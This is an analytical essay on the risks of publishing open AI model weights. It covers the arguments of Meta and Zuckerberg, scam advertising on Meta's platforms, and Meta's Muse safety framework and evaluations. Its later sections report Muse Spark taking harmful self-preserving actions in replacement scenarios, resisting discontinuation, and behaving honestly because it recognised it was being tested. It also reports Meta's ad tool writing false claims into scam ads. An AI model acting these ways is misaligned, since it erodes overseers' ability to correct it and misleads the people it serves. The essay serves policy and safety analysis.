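In practice, there may still be some central control over a published model, because many customers use open models through cloud companies, which can patch or remove the copies they run. The developer can ask these companies to do this, but it can't make everyone else follow. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) adds that open-weight models are often modified and redistributed many times in different countries. The copies can't be recalled. According to the *International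 AI Safety Report 2026*, developers who have built the model into their own products inherit its flaws.

Anyone with a model's weights can also cheaply remove its trained safeguards, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) concludes from earlier studies.

Precautions taken before release last longer. A developer can leave dangerous material out of the training data so the model never learns it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that this can be ten times as effective against harmful fine-tuning as defences added after training, though the model may also lose some useful abilities. It only works for dangers the developer anticipated.

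A developer that hosts its own model also has imperfect control over who uses it. If Anthropic's report is accurate, thousands of fraudulent accounts sent it millions of queries over about three months. But Anthropic could still close those accounts, while Meta had no equivalent way to cut off ChatBIT.

### A worked example

Some invented numbers illustrate how much the loss of control might matter. Suppose 1,000 organisations use a model, and there is a 5 percent chance that someone finds a serious fault in it soon after release. If the developer hosts the model, it fixes the fault for everyone after one month. If the developer has published the weights, 800 organisations install the fix after one month, but the other 200 keep using the faulty version for three years.

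Exposure can be counted in organisation-months, where one unit means that one organisation uses the faulty model for one month. The expected exposure is then:

- Hosted model: 0.05 × 1,000 × 1 = 50
- Published weights: 0.05 × (800 × 1 + 200 × 36) = 400

Publishing the weights multiplies the expected exposure by eight. Organisations that don't update account for 360 of the 400 units, so persuading them to update would help far more than producing the fix faster. If only one organisation in twenty failed to update, the total would fall to about 138.

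This calculation favours hosting in one respect, because it covers only a fault that somebody finds. If nobody finds the fault, all 1,000 organisations remain exposed for three years under either arrangement. Zuckerberg argues that outsiders will find more faults in an open model, and this could make up for the slower repairs.

Suppose the model has a serious fault, and its developer has a 60 percent chance of finding it without outside access to the weights. The average exposure per organisation is then 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 36 = 15 months. With published weights, a fault that someone finds leads to an average of 8 months' exposure. The overall average is again 15 months if the chance of finding the fault rises to 75 percent, since 0.75 × 8 + 0.25 × 36 = 15.

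On these numbers, publishing the weights reduces exposure only if it raises the chance of finding a fault by more than a quarter, which is impossible if the developer would have found more than four-fifths of such faults anyway. Nobody has measured how much outside access changes that chance. The calculation also treats every month of exposure as equally harmful, which would be wrong for a fault that could cause a catastrophe in its first week.

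### If an equally capable open model already exists

The usual reply to the irreversibility objection is the marginal-risk argument that holding back one model's weights achieves little if people can download another model that is just as capable and has similar faults.

In the example, suppose such a model is already available, with the same 5 percent chance of a serious fault and the same slow updates. If the developer only hosts its new model, four-fifths of the organisations decide to run the older open one instead. The expected exposure without publication is then 0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 400 = 330 organisation-months, compared with 400 if the developer publishes. The gap has shrunk from 350 to 70. In general, if a share *s* of the organisations would use the existing open model, the gap is

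350 × (1 − *s*).

It disappears entirely if they all would.

This reply is stronger when better open models are already available. Llama 3.1 405B was the most capable open-weight model when Meta released it in July 2024, so Meta could not point to an equally good open alternative. An American company that now publishes a model weaker than Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3 can make the argument more justifiably. Meta's case on this point has therefore improved partly because its rivals overtook it.

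If open models continue to trail the frontier by about four months, a closed developer's ability to withdraw a dangerous model does not protect the public for long either. Four months could still be useful, for example by giving software companies time to fix the flaws that a new model is good at finding. Another objection to the marginal-risk reply is that small added risks accumulate over many releases.

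### Staged release

A developer can also delay publishing a model's weights, which is irreversible. In a staged release, it gives access to progressively larger groups and publishes the weights only if no serious problems turn up. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* recommends staged release as one way to find faults before a model is widely available, along with giving auditors full access before release.

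In the example, suppose the developer hosts the model for a few months before publishing it, and this reveals half of the faults that people would otherwise have found after publication. Those faults contribute 0.025 × 1,000 × 1 = 25 organisation-months, and the other half contribute 0.025 × 8,000 = 200. The total of 225 is a little over half the figure for immediate publication, but more than four times the figure for a model that stays hosted.

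The early groups should use the model on the developer's servers. Meta gave the first Llama's weights to a limited group, but a leak ended that stage within days. Hosting avoids this problem, but most outsiders then can't study the weights until the last stage, when it is too late to take them back.

### The US government's advice in July 2024

On 30 July 2024, a week after Zuckerberg's letter, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) published its own assessment, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. NTIA, part of the Department of Commerce, wrote the report in response to an executive order by President Biden. It covers powerful models that have both civilian and dangerous uses.

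NTIA considered restricting the publication of weights, actively promoting openness, and a middle course of monitoring the risks while preparing to act. Its *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* chose the middle course, advising the government not to restrict open weights "at this time", to collect and evaluate evidence, and to keep the option of restricting some classes of model later. Akin Gump's *NTIA Releases Report on Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) notes that this conclusion came from a marginal risk analysis.

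This supported Zuckerberg's position, since an agency with no models to promote had also concluded that the government should not restrict existing open models. But NTIA was much less confident than he was, and it did not say that open models would be safer than closed ones. According to Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024), the agency called the marginal risks and benefits extremely difficult to quantify and said it could offer "relatively little insight" into future models.

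Monitoring is a reasonable response to uncertainty, but it is less useful when a release cannot be reversed. If the evidence later justifies restrictions, the government can apply them to the next model, but the one already released will stay in circulation. The evidence may also arrive late. The public learned about ChatBIT because its creators published a paper, which Reuters reported about five months later. A military that kept such work secret would not give even that warning.

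NTIA's option of restricting weights later has also lost some of its value, because American rules on publication don't bind Moonshot or Z.ai. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls the misuse of open-weight models a shared international concern, since the risks cross borders as soon as a developer releases the weights. It proposes research on tools for tracing harmful models and their actions, and on ways to reliably remove dangerous abilities from a model before its release.

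## Scam advertising on Meta's own platforms

China has vast computing power of its own, but most fraudsters and hackers have far less than a large company. Zuckerberg's balance-of-power argument is about these smaller actors, and the only evidence he gives for it in the 2024 letter is that this is how Meta has "managed security on our social networks". In November 2025, Reuters reported on internal Meta documents that make the company a poor example. They indicate that Meta could cut scam advertising sharply when it tried, but often held back because of the cost.

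### The internal documents

The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* collects the two reporters' prize-winning articles. In late 2024, Meta projected that about 10 percent of that year's revenue, or $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods. It estimated that it showed users 15 billion "higher risk" scam ads, those with clear signs of fraud, each day and earned about $7 billion a year from them. In May 2025, its safety staff estimated that Meta's platforms played a part in a third of all successful scams in the United States.

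Meta's automated systems had flagged many of the advertisers responsible, but Meta banned an advertiser only when the systems estimated at least a 95 percent chance of fraud. If the estimate was lower but Meta still suspected fraud, it charged the advertiser more to win its ad auctions. These "penalty bids" made scams less profitable and reduced how many people saw them, but Meta earned more from each scam ad it still sold. A small advertiser could be flagged for financial fraud seven times and keep its account, and some big spenders kept theirs after more than 500 strikes.

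Meta spokesman Andy Stone said the documents gave "a selective view". He called the 10 percent estimate rough and too broad because it included many legitimate ads, but he didn't offer a better figure. The Media Leader later quoted a Meta representative as saying that "real scams" might have made up 3 to 4 percent of 2024 revenue. That would be between $5 billion and $7 billion.

Stone also said that Meta had removed more than 134 million pieces of scam advertising so far in 2025, and that users' reports of scam ads had fallen by 58 percent in 18 months. The first figure can't be compared with the 15 billion a day, since one ad can be shown millions of times. The fall in reports is better evidence of progress, though people may also stop reporting scams if they think it's pointless. In 2023, Meta's staff estimated that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96 percent of valid reports about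 fraudsters sending messages.

### What Meta could do and what it chose to do

These figures alone don't show why so many scams got through, but Meta's Chinese advertising business, which brought in $18.4 billion in 2024, suggests that the company wasn't doing its best to stop them.

Meta calculated that about 19 percent of this revenue came from ads for scams, illegal gambling, pornography and other banned content. It set up a special team, which cut the share to 9 percent in the second half of 2024. According to a document from late that year, Meta asked the team to pause after an "Integrity Strategy pivot and follow-up from Zuck". Meta disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share had risen to about 16 percent. Stone said that the team was always temporary, and that Zuckerberg had not ordered its closure but had told staff to redouble their efforts everywhere, including in China.

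The team had shown that Meta could halve the problem within months. A cut of ten percentage points would cost roughly $1.8 billion a year if no other ads replaced the lost ones, or about 1.1 percent of Meta's total revenue in 2024. Yet a document from February 2025 told the staff who vetted suspicious advertisers not to take actions costing more than 0.15 percent of revenue, about $135 million over six months. Stone said this was a projection and not a hard limit. Even as a rough guide, the figure was far below the cost of a crackdown on the scale of the Chinese one.

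The 95 percent threshold also reflects a choice about costs. Suppose *p* is the probability that an advertiser is a fraudster, *H* is the cost of leaving a fraudster in place, and *C* is the cost of banning an honest advertiser by mistake. A ban is worthwhile when *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which means when

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*).

A threshold of 95 percent makes sense only if wrongly banning a business (*C*) is 19 times as bad as leaving a fraudster alone (*H*). Meta may not have calculated it this way, and penalty bids gave it an option between banning and doing nothing. But if *H* includes the victims' losses, that ratio is very hard to justify.

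More computing power could help by pushing more of the real fraudsters above 95 percent, but it doesn't change the ratio of *C* to *H*. Meta could have stopped more fraud with its existing detection systems by accepting more mistakes.

In 2023, Meta also told its safety staff to restrict their use of its computers and merely "keep the lights on", because it was putting so much into virtual reality and AI. This counts against Zuckerberg's argument, which assumes that institutions with more computing power will use it against bad actors.

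### Advertiser verification

Universal verification, which requires every advertiser to prove its identity before its ads can run, was one of the most effective measures available to Meta and needed hardly any AI. According to a December 2025 article reproduced by the Pulitzer Prizes, Meta's staff recognised that it would reduce scams and thought they could introduce it in any country within six weeks. They estimated that it would cost about $2 billion and could reduce Meta's revenue by up to 4.8 percent. Meta decided to adopt it only where the law required it.

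Taiwan did require Meta to verify advertisers. Regulators threatened a fine of $180,000 for each unverified scam ad, and Meta's staff calculated that the fines could exceed the company's entire profit in Taiwan. Meta rushed to comply. The Taiwanese government says its stricter rules cut investment scam ads by 96 percent and ads impersonating people by 94 percent. These drops can't be attributed to verification alone, because Taiwan also built its own AI system to scan Meta's ads and a website where citizens could report fraud. In its own tests, Meta found that verification immediately reduced scam ads by as much as 29 percent in the places that required it.

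When Meta blocked an unverified advertiser in Taiwan, its systems showed the same ads more often in other countries, which moved some of the harm there and recovered much of Meta's lost revenue. Verification also has weaknesses, which Stone acknowledged when he called it "not a silver bullet". Consultants hired by Meta found that Chinese advertisers were using AI to produce fake identity documents.

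Meta (2026) announced in March that it would expand verification so that verified advertisers bring in 90 percent of its advertising revenue by the end of the year, up from 70 percent. It says the rest will come from low-risk businesses such as local ice cream shops. The change is substantial and, in most countries, voluntary, though it came after months of bad publicity. Because the target is a share of revenue, many small advertisers could remain unverified.

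### Meta's AI tools and the courts

Meta has also helped to write scam ads. As a test, Horwitz paid for ads promising a return of 10 percent a week, which nobody could honestly offer. Before the ads ran, Meta's Advantage+ feature used AI to write ten alternative versions, one of which promised "a steady weekly income with our proven system". Horwitz rejected the alternatives because they made false claims. The original ads reached more than 20,000 people.

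Meta's generative AI tools could weaken one of its main legal defences, Section 230, a US law that generally protects websites from liability for what their users publish. Bloomberg Government's *Meta Set to Face Fraudulent Pennystock Scam Advertisement Claims* (2026) describes a March ruling on claims by investors who had lost money in a share scheme. The investors alleged that the scammers had made their ads with Meta's generative AI, and the judge decided that this allegation was enough to defeat Meta's Section 230 argument at that stage. In a separate case, the same judge found that Section 230 did protect Meta when its algorithms spread scam ads, because the algorithms treated all content alike.

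The investors still lost on other grounds, according to *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026) on Eric Goldman's blog. Law360's *Meta Beats Investors' Suit Over AI-Powered Facebook Scams*, which appears to cover the same case, says that federal securities law barred their state-law claims. Scam victims who were not buying shares might not face that obstacle.

Governments have sued Meta too. The US Virgin Islands did so in December 2025, Santa Clara County in California in May 2026, and Rhode Island in October. Rhode Island accuses the company of using what it knows about its users to help advertisers reach the people most likely to fall for scams (Rhode Island Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Neronha sues Meta for fraudulent advertisements*). Meta called the suit "unfounded" and said it had removed more than 159 million scam ads in the past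 year (Horwitz and Paul, 2026, *Rhode Island Sues Meta Over Alleged Tolerance for Scam Advertising*). Goldman, a law professor, told American Banker that Section 230 could still protect Meta against Santa Clara's claims (*Scam ads used a BofA exec. Now Meta faces the fallout*).

The European Union may be able to do more. On 3 December 2026, the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) said Meta had failed to assess the risk of scam ads, detect the fake accounts behind them and give users adequate ways to report them. It suggested verifying advertisers as one remedy. If the Commission confirms its view, it can fine Meta up to 6 percent of its worldwide annual turnover. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU Says Meta Failed to Stop Scam Ads on Facebook, Instagram* (2026), Meta "firmly" rejected the findings.

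A fine of that size could change Meta's calculation. Six percent of its 2024 revenue of $164.5 billion would be nearly $10 billion, while Meta had expected penalties of up to $1 billion for scam ads. According to a November 2024 document, Meta earned $3.5 billion every six months from the scam ads that carried the most legal risk, almost certainly more than any settlement would cost.

### When more computing power stops an attacker

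The scam documents don't show that open models cause fraud. Meta would have had the same reasons to tolerate scammers if every AI model in the world were closed. They show that Zuckerberg left out a step between having more power than a bad actor and using it to stop them. More computing power can be expected to check a bad actor when:

- the defender can see the attack;
- the defender can act before the damage happens;
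- the defender has an incentive to act;
- the defender gains at least as much from the same model as the attacker does.

Fraud on Facebook should be relatively easy for Meta to prevent because the ads run on its own computers. Meta can examine each ad before anybody sees it and close the advertiser's account. It can't follow some scams once victims move to an outside website or pay by bank transfer, but it has a chance to block the ad before that happens.

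Meta chose to protect the accounts of its main Chinese ad agencies from automatic removal. When its systems flagged ads bought through those agencies, the ads stayed up until a person had reviewed them, which could take days. According to a Meta document, this was long enough for scammers to "accomplish their objectives". More computing power would not have removed the delay, because it resulted from Meta's decision to exempt those accounts.

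AI helps both scammers and those trying to stop them. Scammers have used AI-generated videos of Abby Joseph Cohen, an investment strategist, to draw people into fraudulent WhatsApp groups (Fortune, 2025). Meta can use AI to look for such videos among billions of ads. It is unclear which side gains more, but the Chinese crackdown and the Taiwanese rules suggest that Meta could already prevent much more fraud if it had stronger reasons to.

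Hamza Tariq Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, who told TIME that not all large actors are benevolent, was thinking of authoritarian states. Meta's situation is probably more common. The company doesn't want its users to lose their savings, but it profits from scam ads while other people bear most of the losses.

### The objection that equal access removes the defender's edge

Zvi Mowshowitz raised a different problem with the example. He agrees that Meta protects its networks to some extent, but thinks it can do so because it has much better tools than its attackers. Zuckerberg acknowledges this in the letter when he mentions that the attackers often use smaller AI systems. Yet Zuckerberg recommends giving everyone models of a similar generation, which would remove part of the advantage that made Meta's defence work. Mowshowitz sees no reason to assume that running the same model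 on more chips would make up for that loss.

This is a good objection to the letter's use of the example. But Meta has other advantages that an attacker can't download, including records of billions of accounts and the power to remove any of them. Even if a scammer had the same model, Meta could still see thousands of similar ads from linked accounts, while the scammer would see only their own.

Unlike Meta, most potential victims, such as hospitals and small businesses, can't see an attacker's other activity or close the attacker's account. Mowshowitz points out that many forms of misuse have no clear defender comparable to Meta on Facebook. In those cases, Zuckerberg is relying on a larger institution, such as a government or a security company, to step in.

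Matthew Farrugia-Roberts thinks the argument is circular. If a small-scale criminal obtains a dangerous AI system, he writes, the most likely reason is that a large company built one and released the weights. Under Zuckerberg's plan, criminals would then get the system from the release, and defenders would have to deal with the result. Farrugia-Roberts accepts that criminals can also misuse closed models by getting around their safeguards, but the companies that host those models can at least watch for misuse. He thinks this surveillance is bad for users' freedom but perhaps necessary for safety.

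Mowshowitz's objection is strongest when a release gives criminals something they could not get elsewhere, and Llama 3.1 probably gave fraudsters little of that kind. He expected people to use Llama for spam and phishing aimed at Facebook, but thought they would hardly bother with the largest model because smaller ones were good enough. The Reuters articles attribute the growth of online fraud to AI tools for making ads, cryptocurrency and organised crime, and don't single out Llama.

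Advantage+ also shows that a company hosting an AI tool can prevent misuse but may not choose to. Meta ran the tool and could have made it refuse to improve an ad offering 10 percent a week, but the tool gave the advertiser better versions of the ad.

### Cyberattacks and the August 2026 essay

Zuckerberg made a fuller case in his August 2026 essay, published by Meta as *The Future is for Everyone*. He argues that if only one person had a "cybersecurity superintelligence", an AI far better than any human at breaking into computers and protecting them, that person could get into almost any system. If everyone had one, he argues, every system would become more secure than it is today, because people would use it to find and repair weaknesses.

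The thought experiment compares two extremes, giving a powerful model to one person and giving it to everybody at once. Few people who worry about releasing such models want only one person to have them. A more realistic alternative is to let defenders use a new model first and everyone else later, and the thought experiment does not show whether that would be better or worse than giving it to everybody at once.

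Zuckerberg has reason to expect defenders to win, because governments and large companies can use their extra computing power to search more code than criminals can and so find most of the flaws first. Suppose a program has 20 serious flaws and an attacker has an independent 10 percent chance of finding each. The attacker then has about an 88 percent chance (1 − 0.9^20) of finding at least one. If a defender has already fixed 19 of the flaws, that chance falls to 10 percent.

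That is a large improvement, but only for machines with the fixes installed. If a fifth of the program's users haven't updated, their machines still have all 20 flaws, and attackers can find those flaws by studying the published fixes. The PHP emergency of October 2026 showed how slow and confusing updating can be. More computing power helps find flaws faster, but people still have to take old servers offline, such as those in hospitals.

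Companies also have more reason to protect their own data than to stop attackers from using their systems against others. Zuckerberg proposes protecting what he calls "the long tail of systems" by giving everyone AI with strong cybersecurity abilities, so that even small organisations can defend themselves. This would help those who have the time and skill to use it, and perhaps many more if AI can eventually do most of the work. He thinks the question will be settled once superintelligence can make most of the world's code "verifiably secure", but attacks will happen before then.

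His evidence from 2026 is Hugging Face, which he says relied on open models to patch vulnerabilities after a security incident. By Hugging Face's own account, GLM-5.2 mainly helped it analyse the attack by OpenAI's models. That was a real gain for defenders, but it came after the break-in, so the attacking models had the advantage when it mattered most. Attackers can also download GLM-5.2.

Anthropic's incidents that summer are less encouraging for defenders. The company found the break-ins in its own records, which suggests that the victims hadn't noticed or traced them, and an organisation can't use its computing power against an attack it doesn't notice. These are only a handful of cases, and most came from faulty tests rather than criminals, so they can't settle whether AI has helped attackers or defenders more.

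### Early access for governments

In the essay, Zuckerberg also proposes that leading AI companies give the US government intermediate checkpoints of new models (copies saved during training) before training finishes. The companies would also lend technical staff to help find and fix weaknesses in critical systems. He prefers this to making companies wait for a government review because he fears that even a month's delay could help foreign competitors.

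This proposal is sensible because it would give defenders time to act before attackers had the same model, and it would direct some of the companies' resources to systems they have no commercial reason to protect. It would be less useful if a model gained its most dangerous hacking abilities late in training, shortly before release.

Zuckerberg also now concedes much of Mowshowitz's point. In 2024, he wanted everyone to have models of a similar generation and expected defenders to win by having more computing power. In 2026, he writes that defenders will in some cases have "more advanced models as well", and that the government might have an advantage in using new systems for a period. He now wants defenders to have better tools for a while. Mowshowitz had said that Meta's own defences worked because Meta had better tools.

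It is hard to decide how long the government's head start should last. If officials find a serious flaw in software that millions of organisations use, they may need months to get it fixed everywhere. Zuckerberg accepts that taking longer could be safer when American companies are well ahead, but he opposes a fixed timetable. A company hosting its model could extend the period of limited access if the repairs went badly, but it can't do so after publishing the weights.

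He also suggests that AI companies help law enforcement identify people who try to misuse their systems. Companies can do this for models they host, because they can see the requests. If someone runs a downloaded model at home, the police would need another source of evidence.

### Biological attacks

Biological attack is the least favourable case for the balance-of-power argument. Governments have a stronger incentive to prevent an epidemic than Meta had to stop scam ads. But someone planning an attack with a downloaded model need not use any service that defenders can monitor, and the first sign may be people falling ill.

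The defender may also gain less from the model. AI could help scientists design a treatment quickly, but they still have to test it, manufacture it and get it to patients. An attacker faces physical obstacles too, including obtaining materials and producing a harmful agent that works. The attacker's obstacles may be the best protection available, and defenders can do little to strengthen them with more computing power.

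Zuckerberg seems to recognise this. In Meta's essay, he calls for "additional humility" about biological and chemical risks because history offers little guidance. He notes that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades but have rarely caused a major disaster, perhaps because doing so is less profitable than cybercrime. He recommends controlling the production and distribution of dangerous materials and speeding up the approval of new treatments. Both are reasonable, but they depend much more on laws, laboratories and factories than on who has the most chips.

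The lack of past disasters is only modestly reassuring. If few people have tried to cause one because the work was too difficult, a model that makes it easier could lead to more attempts. A low financial reward would not discourage someone whose aim was to kill. Zuckerberg writes that if harmful examples begin to emerge, "we should adjust our strategy", but by then it would be too late to adjust a model already published.

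## Meta's release decisions on the Muse models

In July 2024, Meta found in tests that Llama 3 gave people no significant help in planning a biological or chemical attack. By April 2026, Meta could not rule out that its new model, Muse Spark, would help them substantially if it had no safeguards. Meta kept Muse Spark's weights private, but six months later it released the weights of a newer version before it had published the full safety evaluation.

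### Testing a model without its refusals

Meta's two Llama 3 studies compared people who had only the internet with people who also had the model. Testers learn little from such a study about the danger of publishing weights unless they first remove the model's refusals, as a downloader could. A determined user could also train the model on specialised material to make it better at a dangerous task than it was at release.

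OpenAI tried to allow for this before it released gpt-oss. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025) describes how the company's researchers used malicious fine-tuning, or training a model to be as dangerous as possible. The fine-tuned model still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was below the company's "High" level of capability. On biological tests, it roughly matched or slightly outperformed the best existing open-weight models. OpenAI concluded that the release might slightly increase what people could do with biology, and went ahead.

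Thinking Machines, an American AI company, did a similar fine-tuning study for its Inkling models and had four independent organisations test them. Its *A Safe Path to Open Weights* argues that showing that a model does not advance dangerous capabilities is "important but not sufficient". The company also considered whether Inkling's accessibility and ease of customisation could make existing abilities easier to misuse.

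Both companies compared their models with open-weight models that people could already download. That standard is easier to meet than Zuckerberg's search-engine baseline, and nothing requires developers to use the stricter one. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a review of open-weight AI and its regulation, found significant differences in developers' safety practices and no commonly adopted standards.

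### Meta's rules of 2025 and 2026

Meta published its first set of rules, the Frontier AI Framework, on 3 February 2025. It covered cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks, but not loss of control. The main question was whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe.

That July, Zuckerberg published a letter about "personal superintelligence", by which he means AI of superhuman ability that each person directs. According to Built In's *Inside Meta Superintelligence Labs*, he wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source" because of "novel safety concerns". He also reported early signs of models improving themselves. His caution is hard to reconcile with his 2024 argument that open models are safer and even help in catastrophic scenarios. If that is right, new safety concerns should have been a reason to publish more.

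Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* replaced the first version on 7 April 2026. It has three risk levels, which Meta assigns before applying any safeguards:

| Level | When a model reaches it under the 2026 rules | Meta's response in 2025 | Meta's response since April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Developing it further could substantially contribute to a catastrophe, or deploying it could uniquely enable one and Meta can't reduce the risk | Stop | Develop with mitigations |
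| High | Deploying it could substantially contribute to a catastrophe | Do not release | Deploy with mitigations |
| Moderate or lower | It could not substantially contribute to a catastrophe | Release | Deploy |

More models should count as high risk under the new rules, because a model can substantially contribute to a catastrophe without being the only thing that makes it possible. But the new rules are looser about release, since Meta may deploy a high-risk model once it has shown that safeguards reduce the risk to "moderate or lower". Meta launched Muse Spark, which it rated high risk, the day after the date on the new version. The old rules might not have blocked Muse Spark, since it might not have met their definition of high risk.

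Meta limits the framework to harms that are plausible, catastrophic, "net new", and either immediate or impossible to remedy. A harm is net new if people could not cause it at the same scale or cost with existing tools other than general-purpose AI. This is close to the search-engine baseline. However, Meta's definition of an uplift study (an experiment on how much a model helps people) now lets the comparison group use "existing AI models" as well as textbooks and the internet, so a new model could show no uplift because an older one was already dangerous.

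The last criterion excludes harms that build up slowly, such as the influence on billions of users that Zuckerberg mentioned in 2024. Meta leaves those to its other safety processes.

#### Rules for publishing weights

Meta assumes that an attacker of a hosted model is skilled and knows the latest jailbreaks, but can only send the model requests. If Meta might publish a model's weights, it assumes an attacker can retrain the model. Meta also commits to training such a model on dangerous subjects itself, to estimate the most anyone could get out of it. If Meta follows through, this would answer the objection to testing a model with its refusals in place.

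Meta promises to publish a preparedness report for each frontier model that sets out its tests and its reasons for release. It also promises to update the report promptly if a change materially alters its risk assessment, and gives the move from a closed deployment to an open release as an example.

#### How Meta defines loss of control

The 2026 framework added loss of control as a risk. Meta defines it as people losing the ability to direct, modify, contain or shut down AI systems that could have a significant effect on the world, with no feasible way to regain that ability. Many of the ways this could happen involve the same few controls failing, so Meta concentrates on two of those controls, testing a model before deployment and monitoring it in use.

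Meta first runs fairly simple checks on a model. One is whether it can reliably finish software tasks that would take a professional at least two hours. Another is whether it can carry out a conflicting side task without doing its main task noticeably worse, an ability it would need to misbehave unnoticed. If the model passes any of these checks, Meta gives it harder tests and looks at how it tends to behave.

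These thresholds do not yet cover self-replication, which Zuckerberg gave as an example in 2024. Meta lists self-replication among the threats that need more research before the company can measure them rigorously.

Meta also thinks loss of control may be about equally likely however a model is deployed, even if it is used only inside the company. This view does not support Zuckerberg's claim that openness reduces the danger.

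### Muse Spark's "high risk" rating

Meta launched Muse Spark on 8 April 2026 as the model behind its Meta AI assistant. The *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April, describes how Meta reached the high-risk rating for chemical and biological weapons. Meta worked with the company Faculty to design 44 tasks, each based on an obstacle that would normally hold an attacker back. Experts wrote a marking scheme for each task. An answer that earned at least half the points counted as "possibly enabling", and one that earned at least 70 percent counted as "likely enabling".

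Meta gave the tasks to a version of Muse Spark without the usual safety training and to three open-weight models that it did not name. The table shows how many tasks each model completed at the "possibly enabling" level or better. Some totals for Model C are smaller because it refused the other tasks.

| Type of obstacle | Muse Spark | Open model A | Open model B | Open model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
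| Chemical | 10 of 15 | 8 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 13 |
| Biological | 8 of 16 | 9 of 16 | 4 of 16 | 4 of 14 |
| Operational, such as planning | 12 of 13 | 12 of 13 | 8 of 13 | 2 of 6 |

These numbers are rough because there were few tasks, experts disagreed about how to mark them, and Model A marked every answer, including its own. The models also had no internet access or other tools, so a real attacker might get more from them. But Meta had a second group of specialists review some of Muse Spark's answers, and they too thought that, without suitable safeguards, the model could make an attack easier.

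Model A, which anyone could already download, did almost as well as Muse Spark. By the standard that OpenAI and Thinking Machines used, this is a fairly good argument for publishing Muse Spark's weights as well, since an attacker without access to Muse Spark could use Model A. If the models are compared with a search engine instead, the same results suggest that both are dangerous, including the one already released. Meta's framework bases its rating on whether the model itself could substantially contribute to a catastrophe, so Model A's availability did not lower Muse Spark's rating.

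The results also weaken the reassurance Zuckerberg offered in 2024. In less than two years, Meta's models went from no measurable uplift to a level of ability that Meta considered dangerous without safeguards. The two sets of tests were different, and the 2026 tasks did not involve human participants, so they do not show exactly how much more help a person would get.

### The safeguards that depend on hosting

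Meta concluded that its safeguards brought the risk down to "moderate or lower". It had filtered the pre-training data and trained the model to refuse dangerous requests. It also put filters around the model. Other systems were meant to deter people who persistently try to misuse it and to monitor each user's activity over time for worrying patterns. Meta withheld some details to avoid helping people get round these defences.

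Meta AI refused 98 percent of the 501 questions about dangerous biology in BioTIER. Claude Opus 4.6 refused 95.4 percent, and two open-weight models, Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek-R1, refused 21.2 percent and 13.3 percent. Meta tested its whole hosted service, including the filters, so a downloaded copy of Muse Spark might not refuse as many questions, even before anyone tampered with it.

Meta's minimum standard is also lower than the 98 percent might suggest. For example, Meta requires safe responses to at least 80 percent of BioTIER's questions in normal use and at least 40 percent under typical attacks, so a system could meet the second requirement while answering more than half the questions unsafely.

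*The Open-Weight Problem*, an essay on biosecurity, names three advantages of a closed model: the company can monitor users, it can add guardrails, and users can't retrain the model. Muse Spark's safeguards relied on all three. If Meta had published the weights, the filtering of the training data would have held up better than the other safeguards, though someone with the right documents could have trained the model on some of the missing material.

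Hosting also let Meta give early versions of the model to a small percentage of users first and fix problems as they appeared. Outside testers found a handful of working jailbreaks, and Meta blocked most of them in Meta AI before the launch.

The filters also made Muse Spark refuse more harmless questions about hacking. The share it wrongly refused rose from 11 percent without the filters to 17.6 percent in Meta AI's Thinking mode and 30.3 percent in its faster Instant mode. A security company running its own copy would have a legitimate reason to switch the filters off.

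Meta did not test what would happen if someone maliciously fine-tuned Muse Spark, because it assumed that users would not have the weights. Its safety case therefore applied to a hosted product, and an open release would have needed a different one.

Meta did not rely on these safeguards in the same way for cybersecurity, because it considered the model too weak at hacking to reach the high level. Under the framework's first cybersecurity check, if a model can solve 75 percent of simple hacking challenges in any category when given ten attempts at each, Meta must test it on harder ones. This check is fairly sensitive, because a model with only a 13 percent chance of success per attempt has about a 75 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten (1 − 0.87^10 ≈ 0.75). Muse Spark solved 65.4 percent of one set of challenges, CyBench, at the first attempt. It solved none of the more realistic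 scenarios in CyScenarioBench.

That rating covered only catastrophes, so it did not rule out smaller attacks such as the break-in during a test that summer, which The Information attributed to Muse Spark 1.1.

### Loss of control and evaluation awareness

Meta rated Muse Spark's risk of loss of control "moderate or lower" as well, although the model did poorly on the Agentic Misalignment test. This test puts a model in invented situations, such as one in which somebody plans to replace it, and records whether it takes harmful action. Muse Spark did so 47.7 percent of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 51.4 percent, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 never did. Meta acknowledged that Muse Spark tended to preserve itself and resist being discontinued.

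The framework gives 50 percent as an example of the highest acceptable score on this test, and the limit applies only to models capable enough to pass certain other checks. It is hard to see why a company would accept harmful actions in almost half of such cases when two competitors' models had none. Muse Spark did much better on MASK, which tests whether a model lies under pressure. It was honest 89.1 percent of the time, compared with Meta's example minimum of 40 percent.

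Meta was reassured mainly by Muse Spark's limited abilities. The model struggled to pursue a hidden objective without doing its main task noticeably worse, and showed little ability to recognise and adapt to the constraints it was working under. Meta concluded that the model could not undermine automated monitoring. This is a reasonable argument for a hosted model that Meta monitors, but a much weaker one for a copy on somebody's own computer, where there may be no monitoring. Meta seems to overlook this difference in its view that loss of control is about equally likely with every kind of deployment.

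Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, examined a version of Muse Spark from shortly before the launch. This version had the highest rate of evaluation awareness Apollo had seen in any model, meaning that it often recognised that it was taking a test. It sometimes identified a scenario as an "alignment trap" and reasoned that it should behave honestly because someone was evaluating it.

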